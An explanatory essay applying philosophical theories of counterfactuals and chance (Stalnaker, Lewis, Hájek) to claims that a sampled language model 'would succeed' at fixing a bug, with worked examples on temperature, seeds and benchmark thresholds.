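# Counterfactuals under chance and the claim that a sampled AI model "would succeed"

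## How sampled models answer, and what "would succeed" means

A counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical case, of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". A is the antecedent and C the consequent. Despite the name, the antecedent need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and offers this as evidence that he did take it. Philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation, knowledge, dispositions such as fragility, and ability, which matters most here. On that analysis, you are able to make tea because you would succeed if you tried.

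People reason in much the same way about AI models. A developer says that a language model can repair a certain software bug and, when pressed, explains that it would repair the bug if someone asked it to. This explanation is a success conditional, which is a conditional about what a model does, might do or has a chance of doing if given a task, used to back a capability claim. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a request once and fail at it the next time, with nothing different except the random numbers. Whether "it would succeed" can be true of such a system depends on where the randomness enters and on what "would" means.

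### From scores to a chance of success

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a study of models at different sampling settings, describes the cycle. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Most systems also apply a temperature, T, which makes the choice more or less random. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, gives the formula, which in slightly different letters is

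p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model has written "The error is in the" and its vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first token has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.665. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential is taken, and the first token's probability rises to 54.60 / 62.99, or about 0.867.

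| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| index | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| parser | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order but widens the gaps between them, so it helps only where the top-scoring token is a good one. If the error is in fact in the index, the same change more than halves the chance of the right word.

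The sampler is the procedure that uses these probabilities and a stream of random numbers to choose tokens. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, "loop" covers the line up to 0.665 and "index" covers the part from there to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 yields "index". At temperature 0.5, the stretch for "loop" reaches 0.867, so the same draw yields "loop". The model then conditions on the chosen token, so two runs that differ at one token can end up with quite different answers.

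Temperature alone never rules a token out. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that every token keeps a probability above zero and that small probabilities add up over a long text. If each step has a 3 percent chance of producing an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. A model can write a wrong line and correct it later, so the paper goes too far in saying that a single such token derails everything after it, but the risk explains why many samplers exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share. In both methods, the sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token from them.

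The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like random draws for practical purposes. A number called the seed usually sets the generator's starting state. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, the numbers repeat when a program uses the same seed and makes the same sequence of draws. If the program makes one extra draw, every later draw shifts by one place.

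Users who want no variation set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so, as *The Token Not Taken* explains, software usually treats this setting as a special case and switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the mathematical limit would split the probability evenly between them, but the software typically takes the one with the lower index. Greedy decoding is at least meant to produce the same output every time for the same input, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as deterministic.

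A fixed answer may not be correct, or even the model's most probable answer. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.5, while another opening word has probability 0.4 and a continuation that is certain. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a text with probability 0.3, although the other text has probability 0.4.

The success chance for a given model, prompt and sampling settings is the probability that one sampled run succeeds. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The success chance is the sum of these products over every output that counts as a success. Nobody can compute this sum for outputs longer than a few tokens, so evaluators estimate it from repeated runs. The success chance still has a definite value once the prompt and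 settings are fixed, and that value changes when they change.

The running example is a model asked to fix one specified bug, a loop that runs one step too far and reads past the end of a list. A run succeeds if the patch makes a failing test pass without breaking any other test. The chance of success is 0.8 under one wording of the request and 0.9 under another that also names the file and quotes the error message. Every failure is an honest miss, meaning the model produces a patch for this bug but the patch is wrong. The model given the second wording is called the 0.9 model.

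### Ability as a conditional

The simple conditional analysis of ability is that x can do something if and only if x would do it if x tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume in the eighteenth century, and notes that its defenders have disagreed over whether the conditional should contain "would" or "might". The entry uses "would" and says the choice makes no difference, but it matters a good deal for a system that draws its words at random.

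One of the standard counterexamples to the analysis closely fits the 0.9 model. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is therefore false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, yet she presumably had the ability to make it. The 0.9 model is in her position on one run in ten. A defender of the analysis can reply that it covers only specific ability, which is being in a position to do the thing on this occasion, and that the golfer keeps her general ability to sink putts like that one. But this reply is of little use to people who evaluate models, because capability claims are about general ability. A developer who says that the model can repair the bug is describing what it can do in general, not on one particular run.

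Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, rebuild the analysis for this purpose. They also want to define general capabilities. Their definition starts from the conditional that if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task. The model has the capability if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this conditional "reliably holds across queries", where a query is one instance of the task.

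The clause about explanation plays the role that "trying" plays for people, without assuming that models have intentions. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for it. A model asked for 23 + 34 answers 57. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "what is the sum of" should not. A model that was only following an instruction to output 57 would fail the first part of the test. Outputs that fail the test don't count as attempts, and excluding them can change the success rate. If ten of the twenty failures in a hundred runs were answers to some other question, the rate among genuine attempts would be 80 out of 90. (In the bug example there are none to exclude.) The test assumes that an unchanged request produces the same output, but a sampled model may vary its wording or even its answer. Either the sampling must stay fixed during the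 test or "the same output" must be defined more loosely.

Harding and Sharadin leave room for fixing the random seed. They identify a language model with its core function, which maps a list of tokens to a vector of logits. They treat everything after that as background conditions, including softmax and its temperature, the sampling procedure, and the seed. The wording of the request is also a background condition. Since their definition requires only that some suitable set of conditions exist, the better wording is the one that matters for whether the model can repair the bug, and the 0.8 wording is a poorer way to elicit the same capability.

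The word "reliably" is harder to interpret. They argue for it with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token from its vocabulary with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a perfect patch, yet very few ability claims are true of it, so a bare possibility of success is not enough. They say the reliability required depends on the capability; for a harmful one such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may already be cause for concern. But their definition measures reliability by how well the conditional holds across queries, and the example has only one query, a single bug with a 0.9 chance of success. If the seed is among the fixed conditions, that query has one outcome and the 0.9 plays no role (and an evaluator could choose a lucky seed). If the seed is left open, "reliably" also has to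 cover repeated runs of one query, and the definition gives no rule for that. Their own short summary still says that the model "would reliably succeed" if it tried, and that "would" needs truth conditions.

### Closest worlds

Most philosophers state these truth conditions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. To judge what would happen if a glass fell, we consider the worlds where it falls and that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. These are usually called the "closest" worlds, and they exclude worlds where bubble wrap appears around the glass in mid-air.

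Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) starts with a way to decide whether to believe a conditional. You add the antecedent to your beliefs, change the others only as much as consistency requires, and check whether the consequent is then among them. His truth condition uses a possible world in place of the adjusted beliefs. For each antecedent, a selection function picks one world in which the antecedent is true and which differs minimally from the actual world. The counterfactual is true exactly when its consequent is true in that world.

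David Lewis thought it implausible that there should always be a single winner. On the condition that Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, lays down, a counterfactual is true if and only if the consequent holds at every closest antecedent-world, and several worlds may tie for closest. (This is the version for finitely many worlds; it needs some repair if worlds can get closer and closer without end.)

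Now suppose that nobody has yet run the model on the bug. In some worlds where somebody does, the patch works, and in others it does not. If all the closest of these worlds are successes, both theories make "it would succeed" true. If successes and failures tie for closest, Lewis's condition makes both "it would succeed" and "it would fail" false. His condition also ignores proportions. One failure among the closest worlds makes "it would succeed" false, just as nine would, so the 0.8 wording and the 0.9 wording would fare alike. On Stalnaker's theory one of the two claims has to be true, since the selected world is either a success or a failure, but there may be no fact about which world is selected. According to Lewis, where he sees a tie, Stalnaker sees indecision between rankings that break the tie in opposite ways, and a counterfactual is true for Lewis just when it is true for Stalnaker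 however the ties are broken.

Stalnaker and Lewis agree about what happens once somebody does run the model. No world is closer to the actual world than it is to itself, so when the antecedent is true, the actual outcome determines whether the conditional is true. This causes the golfer's trouble, and it also causes the opposite problem. If a model with a success chance of 0.01 happens to produce a working patch, then "if someone ran it, it would succeed" is true on that occasion. On the simple conditional analysis, the lucky model therefore has the ability, while the 0.9 model lacks it during a failed run. An evaluator would want the opposite verdict in both cases.

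### Four principles about "would" and "might"

Much of the argument over chancy counterfactuals depends on a few rules of inference. The least disputed is agglomeration: if C would be the case and D would be the case under the same supposition, then both would be. If Ann would bring bread if she came, and would bring wine if she came, then she would bring bread and wine if she came. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* lists it among the minimal rules that hold on both Stalnaker's theory and Lewis's. It holds because if C is true in every world in a set and D is too, then both are true in every world in that set.

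Clash is the principle that "if A, would C" and "if A, might not C" cannot both be true. Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, illustrates it with a speaker who says that she would come down if she jumped, and in the same breath that she could fail to come down if she jumped. The combination sounds plainly wrong. ("Could" and "might" do the same job here.)

Would/might duality is the stronger claim that "if A, might C" is equivalent to the denial of "if A, would not C". On this view, to say that Ben might enjoy the party if he went is just to deny that he would not enjoy it if he went. Duality implies clash, but someone can accept clash and stay neutral on duality.

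Conditional excluded middle is the principle that, for any A and C, either C would be true if A were true, or not-C would be. For example, either this coin would land heads if it were flipped, or it would not land heads if it were flipped. The principle holds on Stalnaker's theory, which selects a single closest world where A is true, and C is either true or false in that world. It fails on Lewis's theory, where several worlds can tie for closest and C can be true in some and false in others. Stalnaker found support for the principle in how people contradict each other. The natural way to deny "if Kennedy were alive, we wouldn't be in this mess" is to say that we would be. The point is less clear with the 0.9 model, because someone who objects to the flat statement that it would repair the bug may think only that the statement is too strong, not that the model would fail.

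Another argument uses probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for a fair coin that nobody flips. Most people give a probability of one half to "if it were flipped, it would land heads", and the same to "it would land tails". The two cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is their sum, 1. That is hard to explain unless one of them is always true. By the same reasoning, a person could give 0.9 to "the model would succeed" and 0.1 to "the model would fail", which leaves zero probability that neither is true.

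Duality and conditional excluded middle conflict. Suppose that the 0.9 model might succeed if someone ran it, and might also fail. Since it might succeed, duality makes it false that it would fail. By conditional excluded middle it would do one or the other, so it would succeed. The same reasoning from "it might fail" shows that it would fail. By agglomeration, it would then both succeed and fail. Lewis kept duality and gave up conditional excluded middle. Stalnaker did the reverse and took "might", in these sentences, to express mostly what is possible as far as the speaker knows. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, sides with Stalnaker because duality looks false when we consider how confident people are in such claims, rather than when they are willing to assert them.

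A developer who claims that the model can repair the bug could therefore try to support this by saying that if someone ran the model, it would succeed, that it might succeed, or that it would have a 0.9 chance of succeeding. Alan Hájek holds that the plain "would" conditional is false whenever there would be any chance of failure. The other two may be true but too weak to support a claim of capability. Which of these conditionals, if any, is true of a model with a 0.9 chance of success?

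## Testing the plain "would succeed" claim against chance

The plainest success conditional about the 0.9 model is "if someone ran it on the bug, it would succeed". In *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2014), Hájek argues that claims like this are false, along with most other counterfactuals people utter. This position is called counterfactual scepticism. One of his stock examples is "if I were to jump, I would come down". Quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance that a jumper does not come down, and he thinks that chance is enough to make the sentence false.

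Hájek reports that philosophers of language tend to think he is crazy to hold this view, while philosophers of science tend to agree with him. The model with a 0.9 chance of success is a less outlandish case than the jumper, because its failures are ordinary events, and anyone who runs it thirty times will very probably see at least one.

The argument applies only where the outcome is chancy, meaning that nothing beforehand settles it. Suppose, then, that the sampler takes its random numbers from a physical device, and that nothing in the earlier state of the world fixes which numbers come out. (Hájek has a further argument, from antecedents that leave details open, which he applies to deterministic worlds as well.)

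### The untossed coin

Hájek holds that if a coin is never tossed, the claim "it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it" is false, because there is no particular way that a chancy process would turn out if it were started. If some further fact meant that the coin would land heads, the toss would not be chancy.

Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief takes it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the other story, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little temptation here to say that one of them must be right. Hájek goes further and says both are wrong.

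The stories also apply to the model. Suppose an engineer runs it on the bug and a disk fault destroys the patch before anyone tests it. The patch either worked or it didn't, though nobody will learn which. Now suppose the engineer never ran the model, and two colleagues disagree about whether it would have succeeded. They may know the model, the prompt, the temperature and the success chance of 0.9. These facts fix the probabilities but not which output would have been sampled, and there is nothing else for them to find out.

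Hájek's slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness", and his argument does not depend on the coin being fair. He deliberately leaves the chance of heads unstated, and he gives the same verdict when tails has a chance of one in a million. Raising the model's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.999999 would therefore not make the claim true. He allows an exception where the antecedent guarantees the consequent, as in "if someone ran the model and it succeeded, it would succeed", but that claim is trivial.

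More recently, Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), has turned the slogan into a truth condition:

A counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C is true exactly when ch_t(C | A) = 1

Here ch_t(C | A) is the chance of C given A, and t is a time shortly, but not too shortly, before the time that A concerns. The time matters because once a run is over, the chance that it succeeded is either 1 or 0. Before the run, the chance of success given a run is 0.9 and the chance of failure is 0.1, so "it would succeed" and "it would fail" are both false. Hájek therefore rejects conditional excluded middle.

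This condition doesn't use closest worlds. Hájek illustrates one reason for dropping them with a coin wired to a Doomsday machine. If the coin lands tails, the machine destroys the world, and if it lands heads, life goes on much as before. The worlds where it lands heads are far more like the actual one, so a theory based on resemblance risks implying that the coin would land heads. Lewis could reply that this kind of resemblance doesn't affect which worlds are closest, but then it is less clear what "closest" means.

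Hájek's chance condition also solves the problem of the lucky model, which has a 0.01 chance of success but happens to produce a working patch. "It would succeed" stays false of that model because its chance before the run was only 0.01. But the condition also makes the claim false of the 0.9 model, whether its run succeeds or fails.

A sampled model very rarely has a success chance of exactly 1. Temperature alone never rules out a token, so every text within the length limit has some probability, including every wrong patch. If any possible text would count as a failure, the success chance is below 1. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude some tokens, which can raise the chance to 1, but only if every text that remains possible is a success.

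### The argument from "might fail"

Someone may be unmoved by the coin and deny that they have misunderstood anything about chance. Kocurek points out that the same reasoning seems to apply to how a coin *will* land, and Hájek does not think that every claim about a future toss is false. For this reason he finds Hájek's other argument more forceful. Applied to the model, it has three steps:

1. If someone ran the model, it might fail.
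2. "It might fail" and "it would succeed" cannot both be true under the same supposition.
3. So it is false that if someone ran the model, it would succeed.

Step 1 follows from the principle that if an outcome would have some chance of happening, then it could happen. Kocurek calls this Chance Ensures Could. For the 0.9 model, the step is about as safe as a premise can be, because an evaluator can point to a log of failed runs. Hájek has to appeal to quantum tunnelling to show that a jumper might not come down.

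Hájek supports step 2, clash, in several ways. "It would succeed" leaves open many possibilities, such as a short patch, a long one or one with a needless comment, but they are all successes. "It might fail" leaves open at least one failure, so the two claims conflict. He also observes that "it might not" is a natural way to contradict a "would" claim and a natural reason to withdraw one. If a tester says that the model might fail and then adds "furthermore, it's not true that it would succeed", the "furthermore" is puzzling because the second claim seems to add nothing new.

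These observations show that something is wrong with asserting the two claims together. They are weaker evidence that the claims cannot both be true, since people also avoid combinations that are true but odd to say. Hájek replies that the claims still conflict when nobody asserts them, for example when someone merely considers them in private.

Clash is also Hájek's main reason for calling the "would" claim false rather than indeterminate. It is plainly true that the model might fail. If that is incompatible with "it would succeed", then "it would succeed" is false. Similarly, if a car is blue all over, the claim that it is green all over is false, not indeterminate. Hájek also accepts would/might duality, but the argument depends only on clash.

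### Why a high chance does not help

A developer might concede that 0.9 is too low but still insist that a good enough model would succeed. This amounts to the rule Hájek calls If High Chance Then Would: whenever C would have a chance above some threshold t if A were true, C would be true if A were true.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95. The 0.9 model falls short, but a model with a 0.99 chance of success on each task meets it. Suppose also that there is a benchmark of 299 tasks, not yet run, on which this second model would get one independent run per task.

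1. If someone ran the benchmark, the model would have a 0.99 chance of success on task 1. This is above 0.95, so by the rule it would succeed on task 1.
2. The same goes for task 2, task 3 and so on up to task 299.
3. By agglomeration, if someone ran the benchmark, the model would succeed on all 299 tasks.
4. The chance of success on all 299 is 0.99^299, or about 0.0495. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 0.9505, which is also above 0.95. By the rule, the model would fail on at least one task.
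5. By agglomeration again, the model would succeed on every task and fail on at least one.

All the conditionals have the same antecedent, that someone runs the whole benchmark, because agglomeration combines only claims made under one supposition. Someone could run the benchmark, so the supposition is possible, but the conclusion is a contradiction. Step 3 is already a problem on its own, since a model like this would fail about three tasks on average.

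The list has to be long enough for the second use of the rule. With 298 tasks, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.94996, just under the threshold. A higher threshold only requires a longer list. For any threshold t below 1, we can pick a per-task chance of success p between t and 1 and find the smallest number of tasks n for which 1 − pⁿ is greater than t.

| Threshold for "would" | Chance of success on each task | Tasks needed for a contradiction |
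|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 69,075 |

Hájek's own example is a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, hypothetically tossed 100 million times. The rule implies that every toss would land heads, although such a series has 100 tails on average and the chance of having none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Lowering the threshold to include the 0.9 model does not help either. With a threshold of 0.85, 19 independent runs on the same bug would produce the contradiction.

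We have to give up either the rule or agglomeration, and Hájek keeps agglomeration, which is less disputed. Someone who gives up agglomeration can say of each task that the model would succeed on it, and still deny that the model would succeed on them all. But they would also have to answer "no" when asked, for each of the 299 tasks, whether the model would fail on it.

The rule also seems to get the meaning of "would" wrong. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, makes this objection to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a counterfactual is true when the chance of its consequent given its antecedent is very high. Suppose a doctor tells your father that he would very probably survive if he took a certain pill, and he takes it and dies. You would have a much stronger case for a lawsuit if the doctor had said that he *would* survive.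 The same difference would matter to a customer who bought a model because of the claim "it would repair the bug". If that claim is true and the customer ran the model, it should follow that the model repaired the bug, but this does not follow if the claim is only "it would very probably repair the bug".

None of this counts against using a threshold to define capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes what models can solve, sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them. Tasks with a probability close to zero count as impossible for the model, and tasks that reach a lower bound, δ, count as ones it can reliably solve. The bound is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. If δ is 0.95, the model in the benchmark example is capable of each of the 299 tasks but not of the single larger task of solving them all in one pass. These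 results don't contradict each other, because the definition does not imply that the model *would* succeed at anything. The problem arises only when someone reports the result as "it would solve this one, and this one, and this one".

### Lotteries

Hájek's lottery argument reaches a contradiction without assuming independence. He sets the threshold at 0.999999 and imagines a lottery that is never held, with 1,000,001 tickets. If it were held, each ticket's chance of losing would be just above the threshold, so by the rule, each ticket would lose. By agglomeration, every ticket would lose together. But the lottery always has a winner, so some ticket would win. At a threshold of 0.95, 21 tickets are enough to produce the same contradiction.

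A language model that writes long answers is a lottery of this kind. Suppose that a working patch is 100 tokens long and that the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The chance of that exact patch is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, even though each token is the most likely one at its step. If every other complete text is also improbable, the rule implies, for each text, that the model would not produce it. By agglomeration, the model would then produce no text at all, which contradicts the fact that it would certainly produce some text.

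Hájek uses a rigged lottery to show that the same thing happens when one result is a strong favourite. One ticket has a 0.9 chance of winning, and a million others share the remaining 0.1 equally. He divides the favourite's win into nine million equally likely ways of winning, each as improbable as a win for any one of the other tickets. For a smaller version, suppose that the 0.9 model has ten possible patches for the bug, each with a chance of 0.1, and that nine of them work. If a chance of only 0.1 were enough to conclude that the model would not produce the faulty patch, it would also be enough to conclude that the model would not produce any of the working ones, and so would not succeed.

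Cournot's principle is a related claim about actual events, that improbable ones do not happen. Hájek rejects this too, since somebody wins the lottery, but he grants that most improbable events do not happen. Someone who predicts that the 0.99 model will succeed on each task in turn will be right about 99 times in 100 and can check this against the record, but there is no such record for claims about what the model *would* have done on runs that never took place.

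### False but worth asserting

If "it would succeed" is false of nearly every model, we need to explain why people keep saying such things without apparent trouble. Hájek's explanation is that each of these false counterfactuals is close to a true one with a probability in its consequent. For example, it is false that I would come down if I jumped, but it may well be true that I would have a 0.99999993 chance of coming down. People who leave out the chance make a rounding error by treating a high chance as a certainty. When the error is small and little depends on it, the false sentence is still assertable, meaning acceptable to say.

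He thinks the true neighbour need not include an exact figure. The real chance may depend on details that the antecedent leaves open, or may not have a sharp value, so "with a chance of at least 0.97" or "with a very high chance" is safer. For the 0.9 model, the corresponding claims are that it would have a 0.9 chance of repairing the bug, that it would have at least a 0.85 chance, and that it would probably repair it. All three are consistent with the fact that it might fail.

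How much rounding is acceptable depends on the situation. Hájek notes that even in everyday talk, reminding someone that some ticket wins can make them take back the claim "if I bought a ticket, it would lose". A developer who will read every patch before using it can reasonably say that the 0.99 model would fix the next bug. The same developer should not say it to a colleague who plans to run the model unsupervised on all 299, because the chance that it would fix all of them is about 0.05, even though each of the 299 claims may be acceptable alone.

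Hájek has changed his mind twice about whether a false counterfactual of this kind is also *approximately true*. In his 2014 journal article, he says that he used to think so but came to have misgivings. A statement that the speed of light is 3 × 10⁸ metres per second is nearly right, because the actual speed is close to that figure. But a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads may still land tails, which is not close to landing heads. By 2025, Hájek is again willing to say "approximately true", because the relevant chance is approximately 1. For success claims, the earlier misgivings seem right. A model that fails one run in a hundred does not produce a nearly working patch on that run, and the patch may be useless. It is enough to say that the claim about the model's chance is true and that the plain claim is sometimes an acceptable shorthand.

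### What happens to the analysis of ability

This defence of everyday talk does not extend to definitions, because the simple conditional analysis of ability requires "it would succeed if it tried" to be true, not just acceptable to say. If Hájek is right and we read "would" literally, the analysis implies that the 0.9 model cannot repair the bug, and neither can any other model with a nonzero chance of failure, even one whose chance of success is 0.999999. It treats all these models the same as one whose chance of success is 0.01. If a model is sampled using temperature alone, the analysis implies that it lacks every ability whose exercise could go wrong, including the ability to add 23 and 34.

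On the literal conditional analysis, a model lacks a capability whenever it could possibly fail. Evaluators do not reason this way, and they should not. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which is about using evaluation results to choose training data, defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. On this definition, even an actual failure on one item does not show that the capability is missing, because the failure may come from chance in sampling, an ambiguous question or a mistake in extracting the answer.

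Hájek sees the same threat to philosophical accounts of causation, knowledge and perception that rely on counterfactuals. Either these accounts are mistaken or there is no causation, knowledge or perception, and he suspects the accounts are mistaken. The same conclusion seems right for conditional analyses of ability, because we can be much more certain that a model that fixes a bug 999 times in 1,000 can fix it than that any particular analysis is correct. Harding and Sharadin's summary, that a capable model "would reliably succeed" if it tried, may avoid the problem if "reliably" belongs to the consequent and refers to a high chance of success. The claim is then about a probability, and Hájek's argument does not apply to it.

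### Premises that can be denied

Other philosophers want to keep the plain "would" claim, but they disagree about where Hájek goes wrong. According to Kocurek, David Lewis denied that every outcome with some chance of happening could happen, on the relevant reading of "could". Keith DeRose and Sarah Moss deny clash. They hold that "it would succeed" and "it might fail" can both be true, although nobody can properly assert them together. Leitgeb's original proposal keeps the high-chance rule but gives up agglomeration. Others hold that the standards for "would" shift with the conversation, so the claim is true until someone brings up the possibility of failure.

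Some philosophers dispute the direct argument from the untossed coin. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, holds that "would" claims can be made true by basic facts about what would have happened, even though nobody can observe those facts. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that "there would be a chance of failure" is compatible with "it would not fail", though he still finds Hájek's slogan appealing. Kocurek himself questions whether the conclusion follows from the premises. On his preferred reading, they show only that it is unsettled whether the model would succeed, as it is unsettled today how tomorrow's coin toss will land, and an unsettled claim need not be false.

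One can also accept Hájek's argument from chance but deny that it applies to most language models. The argument requires outcomes that nothing settles in advance, and most samplers get their random numbers from a deterministic algorithm. His separate argument from unspecific antecedents does not require this, so it would still need an answer.

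## Deciding whether a model's sampling counts as chance

A developer can reply to Hájek's argument from chance that the sampler's pseudo-random generator is a deterministic program, so the model's answer is not left to chance and "it would succeed" can be plainly true.

### What a seed fixes

A pseudo-random generator keeps a number called its state. For each draw, it computes a new state from the old one and converts the new state into a number between 0 and 1. Here is a toy generator with only sixteen possible states, 0 to 15:

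new state = (5 × old state + 3) mod 16, draw = new state / 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. The seed is the starting state. Seed 7 gives 38, whose remainder is 6, so the first draw is 0.375. The next draws are 0.0625 and 0.5, and they are the same every time anyone starts from 7. Seed 8 gives 43, whose remainder is 11, so its first draw is 0.6875.

Suppose the sampler uses the first draw to pick the word after "The error is in the". It picks "loop" if the draw is below 0.665, "index" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "parser" if it is higher. Seed 7 yields "loop" and seed 8 yields "index". Of the sixteen seeds, eleven yield "loop", four (2, 5, 8 and 15) yield "index", and one (12) yields "parser". These shares of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 are already close to the model's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Real generators have billions of possible states or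 more, and their shares come much closer.

*The Token Not Taken* extends this from one token to a whole answer. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, sampler and generator state, and their arithmetic repeats exactly, they compute the same probabilities and make the same draw, so they pick the same token. Both then have the same text and the same new generator state, so every later token matches too. The paper includes code to try this on two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model.

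The quick reply is therefore right about a run whose starting state is settled. But "if someone ran the model" describes a run that may never happen, and that run would still need a starting state. When nobody sets a seed, software commonly takes one from the clock or from unpredictable events that the operating system collects. If the exact moment of the request is a matter of chance, so is the seed, and so is the answer, even though the algorithm is deterministic.

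### Whether a deterministic process can have chances

Even if the state is settled, philosophers disagree about whether success could have an objective chance of 0.9, meaning a chance that is a feature of the world and not just a degree of belief. *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?* (Bradley, 2017) surveys the dispute.

The case against such chances starts from the definition of determinism. A world is deterministic if every world that has the same laws and matches it at one time also matches it at all other times. Suppose success has a chance of 0.9 at noon, just before a run. Then success and failure are both possible, so there are two worlds with the same laws and the same facts at noon, one where the run succeeds and one where it fails. That contradicts determinism, so every chance in a deterministic world must be 0 or 1. The facts at noon include the generator's state,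 and only one patch can result from that state. On this view, the 0.9 only measures our ignorance of the state. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls such probabilities "epistemic chances", and Lewis called them "counterfeit".

Aidan Lyon supports this side with an argument about how chances guide belief. Someone who knows that an event has a chance of 0.9 should normally be 90 percent confident of it. But an engineer who knows the seed and the program can work out the model's answer in advance, and so should not stay at 90 percent. Lyon still thinks such probabilities are objective, but he calls them "counterfactual probabilities" rather than chances.

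Luke Glynn defends chances in deterministic systems by relating them to a level of description, as do Christian List and Marcus Pivato. Two boxes of gas can have the same temperature and pressure while their molecules are in different places, so facts at a coarser level can leave open what the finer facts settle. What is possible also depends on which facts we hold fixed. In Lewis's example, a man can speak Finnish if we hold fixed only the facts about his vocal cords, but not if we also hold fixed that he never learned it. The argument from noon therefore shows only that a process with a 0.9 chance of success is not deterministic at the level where it has that chance. For the model, this is the level of the prompt, the weights and the temperature. Two runs can match in all three and end differently, even though the seed settles each outcome at a finer level.

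Michael Strevens, developing an idea of Henri Poincaré's, explains why these coarser probabilities are so stable. In many deterministic processes, the starting conditions for different outcomes are so thoroughly mixed that almost any smooth spread of starting conditions gives nearly the same share of each outcome. In the toy generator, two of the seeds from 0 to 7 yield "index", and so do two of the seeds from 8 to 15. A user who favours low seeds and one who favours high seeds will both see "index" a quarter of the time. But a laboratory that always uses seed 42 has no spread, so it gets the same result every time. Bradley raises the related difficulty that a deterministic world has only one actual starting condition, with one outcome.

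If Glynn is right, the quick reply fails because the 0.9 is a real chance, whatever kind of generator the sampler uses, and "it would succeed" is false by Hájek's condition. If Schaffer is right, the chance of success is 1 or 0 once the state is settled, so either "it would succeed" or "it would fail" is true. This helps the developer less than it seems to, because "it would fail" is then true for about one state in ten.

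Glynn's view fits evaluation practice better. The success chance explains why about 90 runs in 100 succeed, and replacing the generator with a physical device wouldn't change anything an evaluator measures. But even if the developer sides with Schaffer, they still face a second argument from Hájek, which doesn't depend on this dispute.

### What "if someone ran it" leaves open

Hájek thinks that most counterfactuals would be false even in a deterministic world, because their antecedents are unspecific. His slogan for this is "indeterminacy undermines wouldiness". In one example, a very thin glass has a small tough spot on its base and breaks if struck anywhere else. He says that "if someone struck the glass, it would break" is false, even though no chance is involved, because someone might strike the tough spot.

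Hájek supports this verdict with what he calls the poisoning principle, that one bad case is enough to make the whole conditional false. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false because of Baghdad, and it stays false if we add Naples, Venice and Florence to the list. He then treats an unspecific antecedent as a long list like this one. "If I jumped" covers every exact way of jumping, including a few freak arrangements of molecules from which the jumper would not come down.

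"If someone ran the model on the bug" likewise covers runs with seed 0, seed 1, and so on. If there are 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion, then a success chance of 0.9 means about 430 million of them produce a failed patch. Even a model with a success chance of 0.999999 has about 4,300 failing seeds. By the poisoning principle, one failing seed is enough to make "it would succeed" false, and an evaluator can find one for the 0.9 model by trying a few dozen seeds.

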